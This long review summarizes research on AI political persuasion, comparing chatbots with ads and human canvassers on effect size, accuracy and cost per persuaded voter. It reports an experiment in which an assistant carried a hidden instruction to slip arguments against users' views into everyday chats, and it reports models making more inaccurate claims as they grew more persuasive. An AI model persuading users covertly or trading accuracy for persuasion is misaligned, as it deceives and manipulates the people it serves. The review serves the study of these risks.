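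With ten messages, the campaign can expect to get one that is about 27% more effective than average, which would cut its cost per vote by about a fifth. This gain is larger than the gain from personalization in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but the figures here are invented, and real messages on some issues may differ less.

An LLM could write a hundred messages as easily as ten, but with the same number of respondents the campaign would do worse than with ten, because it would often pick a message that scored well by chance. It would need ten times as many respondents to test a hundred messages as accurately as ten, and the expected gain would then be 1.8 points. Dropping weak messages early would save some of the money spent on respondents, but the campaign would still have to pay them, however little the writing cost.

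A campaign that has already tested its ads on thousands of people can check whether Democrats and Republicans prefer different ones without paying for another test, although each party's result will be less precise because it rests on fewer respondents. A test costs too much for most local candidates, but a national party could pay for one and give the best messages to hundreds of candidates running on the same issues.

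## Survey experiments on AI conversations about politics

Letting readers reply can make a good general argument considerably more persuasive, although tailoring it to them usually adds little. The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 for three survey experiments, in which 19 LLMs argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

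Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of having a conversation with it. GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points with a message and about 10 with a conversation, a gain of 41%. The gain for GPT-4.5 was 52%. In practice a conversation costs more to arrange than a letter, but if they cost the same, a 41% gain would lower the cost per net vote by 29%.

Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage in 2024. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, summarizes their result as showing that neither customized messages nor conversations were more persuasive than a single basic argument. The two findings may not conflict. Argyle and colleagues measured small effects, and a 41% gain on those would be at most 1.6 points, too little for their experiments to detect reliably.

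### Candidates and policies

Most of these experiments measure opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on opinions about candidates, conducted during the 2024 US presidential race and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who favored an opposing candidate by around 10 points.

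Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, which divided voters less along party lines. The shift was nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Field experiments on human campaigning have also found that ballot measures are easier to influence than a presidential race in which voters already know both candidates.

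Even 4 points is several times the effect of a typical political ad, but a change in someone's rating of a candidate doesn't always change their vote. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. Only people near the middle are likely to switch, and the average shift doesn't show how many of them there are.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, counted the people who ended up on the chatbot's side. They ran two experiments in the United States with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, conversations raised the share of participants who would let undocumented immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. In Chen, Kalla and Le's earlier study with three other researchers, an older model had done no better than a video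 on the same proposal. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted 13.6% of participants and a video about 5.9%, although the video figure comes from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. (A technical fault had replaced the new video with a blank page.)

These figures look much larger than those in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, partly because the two teams measured different things. If a fifth of participants start at 45 on a 0–100 scale and a conversation moves each of them to 55, the average rises by 2 points, but the share who agree (those above 50) rises by 20 percentage points.

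The video also lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. If those conversations took nine minutes, the average in the British experiments, the video changed several times as many minds per minute of attention. A campaign that can hold a voter's attention for only half a minute would learn little from the chatbot's better score.

Both research teams found that AI moved people further toward liberal positions than toward conservative ones. In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. GPT-5 won over 20.9% of people when it argued for the more liberal policy and 11.9% when it argued for the more conservative one. This doesn't establish that AI helps Democrats, because the two arguments went to different groups of people, and those who heard the liberal one may have held weaker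 views to begin with.

### AI against human persuaders

Whether a campaign should replace its staff with AI depends on how persuasive each is. Until 2025, they seemed equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI had an advantage of 0.02 standard deviations. On a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, with a confidence interval from about 1 point in favor of humans to 2 points in favor of AI.

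That average combines very different experiments. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single message. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes most of the variation to the model, the topic and whether people could reply. This is plausible, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that their analysis of those factors may be fitting noise, because it estimates five effects from twelve results.

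*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. People in the UK exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. The table shows the humans' results.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
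| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a £1,000 prize. During coaching, they practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average. The canvassers had a harder task than the others because they normally talk to people face to face and here had to type.

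Typing speed explained most of the gap. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage may shrink over the phone, where reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes and the listener can hang up. In the earlier example of a $2 call, the AI only had to match a human caller. These results make it more reasonable to assume that it could, at least for text.

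Most of the effect wears off within weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after slightly longer. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. By these figures, a conversation held a month before election day has a little over a third of the effect of one held the day before, and costs nearly three times as much per vote.

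### Why conversations work

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. The most successful, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two others did worse than that simple instruction. One, modeled on canvassers' long conversations about personal experience, had the model draw out the participant's views before arguing. The other had it appeal to the participant's moral values.

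Each additional factual claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Lin and colleagues forbade their chatbots to use facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half. Slowing the AI to human speed made it less persuasive because it made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation compared with about 37 at full speed. Human persuaders who made more claims also changed more minds, while those who relied on stories or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

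Nobody knows why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person. In the second case, a long conversation would have the same effect as tailoring without any data on the voter, which might help explain why personal data added less than one point in the British experiments.

Chen, Kalla and Le told chatbots to use more facts, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, and found that its effect depended on the model. A campaign that relied on this instruction alone could still lose votes. The table gives results from their second experiment, in points.

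| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The differences for Claude, Gemini and Grok are small enough to be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 probably isn't, because GPT-4.1 had a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Averaged over both instructions, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least in both experiments. But a campaign would use whichever instruction worked best for its model, and by that measure GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are equally persuasive.

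Chen, Kalla and Le then had an LLM score 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Opinions moved furthest when the chatbot urged the person to do something, such as call a state representative. GPT-5 did this often when it wasn't instructed to use facts. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with persuasion. These are only correlations, and the causation in the strongest one could be reversed, since a chatbot may ask people to act only after they already agree.

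### The cost in accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. When told to use facts and evidence, the March version got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions.

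Combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training raised the persuasive effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.1, and the share of inaccurate claims rose from 16% to 30%. A voter would therefore hear, on average, between six and seven false or misleading claims in each conversation instead of about one.

False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the errors is that models get more claims wrong when they have to produce many quickly. But voters don't punish the errors. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt lied to (a correlation of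 0.05).

Letting its chatbot make mistakes therefore does a campaign little harm with voters, though a reporter or an opponent might find the mistakes. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for candidates on the left.

Campaigns with a sound case would probably lose much less from a rule requiring accuracy than other campaigns would, since they can use true arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had LLMs argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories.

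Warning voters is another possible defense. In two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings cut the effect of AI persuasion by 48%, from about 8.4 points to 4.4. This is a large reduction for something so easy to write, but as with any other message, someone has to get voters to read it.

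### Persuading people to act

Campaigns also need supporters to donate, volunteer and vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. The study included 14,779 people in the UK, who counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

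Telling the model to use facts about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still produced a gain of 16.2 points. Telling it to help people plan when and how they would act produced a gain of 21.2 points, and letting it choose from all the techniques produced a gain of 23.7 points.

In the first experiment, the combinations of model and instruction that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behavior. Their warning is fair, but 15 combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since the confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5.

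Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign may therefore need one chatbot for persuasion and another for mobilization.

AI also did well at raising money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased donations by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased them by about 7 pence. When the participants got another £1 four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

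In both studies, people could act immediately after the conversation, signing took little effort, and the donations were pennies. A voter has to remember the conversation on election day and then go to a polling place. The donation result may still be relevant to a campaign, since a chatbot can ask for money before the supporter leaves. In the contest model by Cole and colleagues, the cost of raising a dollar determines a candidate's chances.

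### Can a cheap model match the best?

Larger models are more persuasive, but not by much, which limits the advantage of whoever can pay for them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a model trained with ten times as much computing was about 1.6 points more persuasive. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o was twice that, though they were thought to be the same size. The difference came from post-training, the further training that turns a model that has learned from a huge body of text into a useful assistant.

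The researchers also post-trained Llama-3.1-8B themselves, a model that anyone can download and run on a good laptop. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, Llama drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. Training Llama to imitate successful conversations, by contrast, had no detectable effect.

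| Model | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary chat training | about 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the reward model | about 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 |

The small model matched one of the previous summer's leading commercial models, but not the best one available. In the simple contest model, if two campaigns had equal budgets and campaigned only through AI conversations, the one whose AI had an 11.8-point effect would beat the one whose AI had a 9-point effect 57% of the time.

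The reward model wasn't cheap either. At the £12 an hour that the same research group paid in later experiments, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. The reward model was also a version of GPT-4o, so this method still depended on a commercial developer. But a party or an advocacy group could pay once and share the result with every candidate it supports. Richer campaigns would gain less from doing the same with a leading model, because the reward model made leading models only about 0.6 points more persuasive.

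Most campaigns would find it easier to rent a leading model for a few cents per conversation, but they then need to know how to instruct it. A campaign that told GPT-5 to use facts and evidence would have got 11 points instead of 20.4, a bigger loss than from using the small model. Chen, Kalla and Le held about 600 conversations for each combination of model and instruction, so comparing two instructions for one model would take about 1,200. At the same £12 an hour, that would cost roughly £2,200, too much for many council candidates but not for a congressional campaign.

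Access then depends mainly on the companies that run the models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could afford the same model, developers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. So far the models have rarely refused ordinary political work. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, every model argued as instructed in every conversation, and in the second the only exception was when Claude presented both sides. But developers can block some uses. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. A campaign that lost access could switch to an open model. Based on the 2025 experiments, this would reduce the persuasive effect of each conversation by about three points.

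## Estimates of the cost per persuaded voter

A campaign can use a leading model for a few cents per conversation, but it also has to find people willing to talk to the model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated the combined cost and compared it with the cost of video ads. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the version of their paper published in 2026 in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with ads. The preprint's upper estimate for chatbots is $74, and the calculations below use the preprint's inputs.

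Chatbots are estimated to cost less per persuaded voter than ads only because of a very pessimistic assumption about ads and a very optimistic one about chatbots. If ads work as well as the typical expert in the study expected, they cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

### The experiments behind the estimate

The estimate rests on two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in all. In the first, a chatbot and a teacher's video about college fees were equally persuasive, even after five weeks. The chatbot introduced itself to some participants as an AI and to others as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, Texas. This made no detectable difference, so a campaign would probably gain little by hiding that its chatbot is a machine.

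The video lasted three minutes, much longer than a normal political ad, so the second experiment used campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the immediate effects in percentage points.

| Position argued for | Chatbot | Video ad |
|---|---|---|
| In-state college fees for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| No increase in the federal minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
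| Transgender people may use the restroom matching the gender they live as | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three issues, chatbots and ads persuaded almost exactly the same share of people, though the ads did slightly better on the full five-point answer scale. The researchers didn't survey these participants again, so the cost estimate's figure for lasting effects comes only from the first experiment and its three-minute video.

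The chatbots may have performed below their potential. Their instructions, based on training materials for canvassers, were to listen, show compassion and keep each reply under 60 words. In later experiments, long replies full of factual claims were usually more persuasive.

### From a conversation to a vote

To get the cost per persuaded voter, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of a conversation by its lasting effect, which they put at 5 percentage points:

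cost per persuaded voter = (recruiting + computing) ÷ 0.05

They tried three ways of recruiting people. The table breaks down the cost for each, assuming that computing cost five cents per conversation in all three.

| Recruitment | Recruiting | Computing | Total per conversation | Per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | $3.63 | $0.05 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.59 | $0.05 | $2.64 | $53 |
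| Prolific | $2.34 | $0.05 | $2.39 | $48 |

The first Meta ad cost less than $14 per thousand accounts reached, but it started few conversations. Of the 14,523 accounts it reached, 650 clicked, and 55 of those typed something to the chatbot.

Offering a $1 gift card attracted more people, but many seem to have wanted only the dollar. Of the 248 people who took the survey, 168 gave an email address to claim the gift card, but only 102 typed at least one statement and only 73 typed two or more. Counting only those 73 as having had a conversation raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73, about the same as without the payment. Paying only the 102 who typed something would have lowered the $53 figure to about $40.

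All these figures are marginal costs, so they leave out fixed costs such as designing the ads and running the four pilot studies used to check the chatbot's instructions. The figure for video ads also leaves out the cost of making the video.

The 5-point effect is also approximate. The appendix reports that the chatbot had a lasting effect of 6.9 points on the question about college fees alone, while the average across all three questions about benefits for undocumented immigrants is closer to 5. Using 6.9 would lower the $74 estimate to $53, with a range of about $37 to $98 from chance variation in the survey alone. But the cost of ads would fall by a similar proportion, because the video's lasting effect on the same question was 7.0 points.

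The term "persuaded voter" overstates what the researchers measured. They counted people as persuaded if they moved from opposing the policy, or having no opinion, to supporting it. That shift might change their vote in a referendum but probably not in a race between two candidates.

### Different assumptions for ads and chatbots

For video ads, Chen and colleagues started with the same lasting effect of 5 points but assumed that only 1% of it would survive outside a survey. At $50 per thousand showings, this gives

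$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

They chose the lowest answer in their survey of experts because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For chatbots, however, they assumed a pass-through rate of 100%.

The following table changes only the pass-through rate for ads and the price of showing them, and keeps the paper's other inputs. Only the $100 figure in the table comes from the paper.

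| Pass-through rate for ads | Lasting effect in points | Cost per persuaded voter at $50 CPM | At $8.10 CPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | 0.05 | $100 | $16 |
| 2% | 0.10 | $50 | $8 |
| 14% (median answer) | 0.70 | $7 | $1.16 |
| 60% (highest answer) | 3.00 | $1.67 | $0.27 |

At $50 CPM, ads become cheaper than chatbot conversations with people recruited through unpaid Meta ads once the pass-through rate exceeds 1.4%, and cheaper than conversations with people recruited on Prolific once it exceeds 2.1%. At the median answer of 14%, ads cost about a tenth to a seventh as much as chatbots.

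The last column uses the top of Google's price range for YouTube ads. Even at that price and with a 1% pass-through rate, ads cost less per persuaded voter than chatbots. Chatbots are therefore cheaper only if ads are both expensive and almost completely ineffective.

The $50 price comes from the 2024 election season, but the researchers bought their Meta ads in February and March 2025, when few campaigns were advertising. If prices on Meta doubled during an election season, the unpaid ad's $74 per persuaded voter would rise to $146.

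Some difference between the two pass-through rates is reasonable. A campaign pays for a video ad even if the viewer looks away, but it counts a conversation only if the person types something, so the $3.68 already includes the cost of finding someone attentive. Also cutting the chatbots' effect to 14% would count inattention twice.

But assuming that 100% of the effect carries over to people recruited through Meta is still too high. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came from Meta. In the first experiment, the typical participant replied about four times and wrote almost 100 words, whereas the Meta estimates include anyone who typed a single statement. If half the effect carried over, the cost per persuaded voter would be $96 to $147.

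Persuasion may be much weaker when people haven't agreed to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that a chatbot that worked its arguments into everyday use shifted support for a policy by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

The $7 figure for ads shouldn't be taken literally either. It implies that one showing changes the minds of 0.7% of viewers for at least five weeks. In the field experiments on general elections, even a visit or a letter changed only about 0.13% of votes, and the true effect could be zero. At 0.13%, a five-cent ad would cost $38 per vote. The experts were also judging an easier change to achieve, the video's effect on attitudes to immigration one day after viewing. Their median answer is more plausible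 for a ballot measure, where campaign contact works much better.

This makes it hard to say what ads or chatbots would cost per persuaded voter in a real race. The comparison still doesn't support the claim that chatbots are cheaper, because most of the reasons to doubt that ads work in a presidential race, such as voters having already made up their minds, apply to chatbots too.

### What cheaper or better models would change

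Computing accounts for about $1 of the $74, so making it free would save a campaign less than 2%. A model that cost ten times as much to run would raise the total only to $83, and would be worth using if it made conversations more than 12% more persuasive. Campaigns therefore have little reason to choose a cheaper model unless it is nearly as persuasive.

AI saves much more by replacing the person who would otherwise type the messages. If someone paid $25 an hour spent ten minutes on each conversation, their wages would add $4.17 per conversation, and the cost per persuaded voter would be $156 with the same recruitment and the same effect. By this calculation, AI cuts the cost of persuading people through online conversation by about half, though it doesn't make it cheaper than ads.

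Newer models might increase the saving, but results on college fees from two studies don't show that they do. In 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le found an effect of 20.3 points for chatbots and 13.5 for a campaign ad. In the 2025 study, the older model also had an effect of 20.3 points, and the ad had an effect of 19.1. The chatbots' lead grew because the ad did worse. The two studies used different participants and instructions, so the newer models may still be better.

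If a new model raised the lasting effect by half, from 5 points to 7.5, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $32 and $49, and ads would need a pass-through rate of 2.0% to 3.1% to match that cost. For chatbots to match ads at the experts' median rate, the lasting effect would have to be at least 33 points, which is more than most chatbots achieve even immediately after a conversation.

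A campaign could save more by reducing the number of people who leave before the conversation starts. Each click on the unpaid Meta ad cost 31 cents. If everyone who clicked had talked to the chatbot, a conversation would have cost 36 cents and a persuaded voter about $7, the same as with ads at the median rate. No campaign could keep everyone, but keeping a third of them instead of a twelfth would lower the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to about $19.

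Conversations held well before an election cost more per vote because the effect fades. If 1.9 points remained, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found after five to ten months, each persuaded voter would cost $126 to $194 at the prices Chen and colleagues paid. This estimate is rough because the 1.9 points are an average shift on a 100-point scale, not the share of voters persuaded.

### How many people will talk to a chatbot

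A low cost per vote is useful only if a campaign can win enough votes at that price. Prolific is the cheapest source of conversations, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes, spread across the country.

On Meta, the ad offering $1 reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person typed at least two statements. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing it to 130 million people, about half of American adults, would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. At the prices they paid, this would cost about $4.2 million. They consider 57,000 a possible upper limit, because people respond more readily to a university than to other organizations.

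They concluded that ads are much easier to scale up, but their cautious assumption of a 1% pass-through rate for ads hides most of the difference. Google's figures suggested that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people, which at that rate would win 21,000 votes for about $2.1 million. That is 500 votes per million people reached, only slightly more than the 440 per million for the Meta ad. At the median rate of 14%, the same YouTube ads would win 294,000 votes.

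Ads are also easier to repeat than conversations. A campaign can show a second video to the same 42 million people, though it will probably have less effect than the first. Someone who ignored an invitation to chat is likely to ignore the next one too, so a campaign with $42 million couldn't expect ten times as many conversations as one with $4.2 million.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues, as Chen and colleagues do, that persuasion research pays too little attention to reach. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept that this applies to their own results. Pieces of online content differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness, and the conversations in their experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, more time than most people would give a campaign without being paid.

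Small campaigns would run out of people to advertise to soonest. A city council candidate who needs 200 more votes would need 4,000 conversations, which would cost roughly $15,000. But at the paid Meta ad's response rate, the candidate would have to reach about 450,000 people to get that many conversations, and most council districts have far fewer residents. In a district of 50,000 adults, showing the ad to everyone would win about 22 votes.

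## Field experiments on AI persuasion in everyday use

A campaign has to pay for each conversation with a voter, but the companies that run popular chatbots already hold millions of conversations a day. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The claims were so out of place that they made the news. A company that instructed its chatbot to be subtle might go unnoticed for longer. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot to find out how many people's minds this subtler persuasion could change.

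### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. The assistant ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. It could search the web, create images and speak, and participants could import their preferences from other chatbots. For four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version. The researchers paid them to complete tasks with it, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. Their trust in it rose slightly.

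The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version of the assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The assistant was to raise the subject only when a conversation gave it a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and to spend no more than a sentence or two on the argument. Velez and colleagues call this stealth persuasion. Everyone else kept the ordinary assistant, and 632 of them were due to have a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly against their view, as in a typical survey experiment.

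Basic income was a favorable topic for the persuader because many Americans have no firm opinion on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into everyday talk about money and work. An AI company might also want to promote it, since people in the industry have discussed it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
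| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the full scale and indistinguishable from zero on the $1,500 proposal. It also showed no sign of building up over time. The stealth group's opinions did not differ detectably from everyone else's in any of seven weekly surveys during the treatment.

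If we treat the open conversation as the survey experiment and the eight weeks as real conditions, the pass-through rate is about 9%, or 5% on the $1,500 proposal. That is not far from the typical expert's guess of 14% for a video ad, although the confidence interval runs from zero to about 19%.

### Why so little got through

The average person in the stealth group had about 65 conversations in eight weeks, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of them, or roughly two. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. This nearly doubled that share, but 40% still never saw a mention. Without those additions, reaching as many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

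Rarity explains only part of the gap. About half the group had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 SD, but it was less than a fifth of that. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD among the people who had such a conversation.

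Some of the remaining gap is probably due to the effect fading, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas participants might have read the assistant's remark weeks before the final survey. For people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving the argument was 0.14 SD, still only two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Participants also in effect selected themselves into this group by what they chose to talk about.

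The remarks were also short. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In the experiments described earlier, chatbots persuaded people by supplying many factual claims, and a brief remark in a conversation about something else has little room for those. Hearing the remarks more often didn't seem to make them more persuasive. The third of users who had the most openings because of their habits averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

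An earlier test gives some reason to doubt that the instruction was badly written. During the first four weeks, the researchers checked a similar instruction by telling the assistant to present social media favorably to some participants and evenly to others. They paid both groups to discuss social media with it. Opinions moved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. So an undisclosed slant changed opinions when people had been given a reason to talk about the subject.

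The assistant also argued more easily for a basic income than against it. People assigned to hear the case for the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to the case against. An opponent has to bring up the policy and explain it before criticizing it, and the assistant often conceded its benefits along the way. The stealth effect was 0.06 SD on people who had opposed the policy and 0.02 SD on those who had supported it. In the open conversations, supporters moved further than opponents. A company might therefore have more success promoting a new idea this way than stopping one.

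### What it costs the company

Even this restrained version bothered some users. On five-point scales, the stealth group rated the assistant 0.13 points higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also 0.13 points less willing to recommend it and 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. These differences are small, but each is larger than the 0.05-point gain in persuasion.

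The stealth group sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the assistant about as much. But all participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so people who disliked the assistant had a reason to keep using it that users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

A company could argue harder, but people would be more likely to notice. Participants rated the openly persuasive conversation far higher than a neutral one for bias (1.28 SD) and for trying to persuade them (1.55 SD). Velez and colleagues also took 437 opening messages from users and generated a second reply to each, using the openly persuasive instruction. A separate model that predicts which answers people prefer scored the subtle reply higher in 67% of cases. When the openly persuasive instruction produced a reply that didn't mention basic income, the two replies scored about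 the same, which suggests that the arguing itself lowered the score.

Nobody knows how many customers a company would lose over stealth persuasion. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million American users and changes the minds of 1% of them, or 100,000 people. If 1% of users also left, and each was worth $60 a year, the company would lose $60 in the first year for each person it persuaded. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would pay about the same per person persuaded. If the company wasn't caught and no users left, the persuasion would cost it almost nothing.

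### How far the result extends

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The issue was one on which people were easier to persuade, the payments kept them talking, and the researchers changed the home screen to create openings for persuasion. Velez and colleagues would expect less persuasion on abortion or immigration, where people's views are firmer. Those subjects also came up less often. Immigration appeared in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

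Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources. People had used the assistant for only a month before the treatment began, much less time than many have spent with ChatGPT. The consent form also mentioned that they might see persuasive information. This may have made them wary, but it can't easily explain the tenfold gap, because the people who had the open conversation agreed to the same form.

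The sample was unusual too. Participants were willing to use an unfamiliar chatbot for three months for pay, and 52% of them were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of all registered voters in the three states. The experiment also can't show how long either effect lasts, because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey when the first one found so little.

A campaign doesn't own a popular chatbot, so it can only influence one indirectly, by publishing material written for the chatbot to find in its searches and repeat. Marketers call this generative engine optimization. Velez and colleagues did not test it, but they think biased sources could have larger effects than those they measured.

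### How often voters bring up elections

A chatbot does not need to steer the conversation toward politics when the user raises it first, but users seem to do this rarely. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported on 250,000 American conversations from the week of September 21 in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, came up in 5.75% of them, and elections or voting in 0.51%. Users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations.

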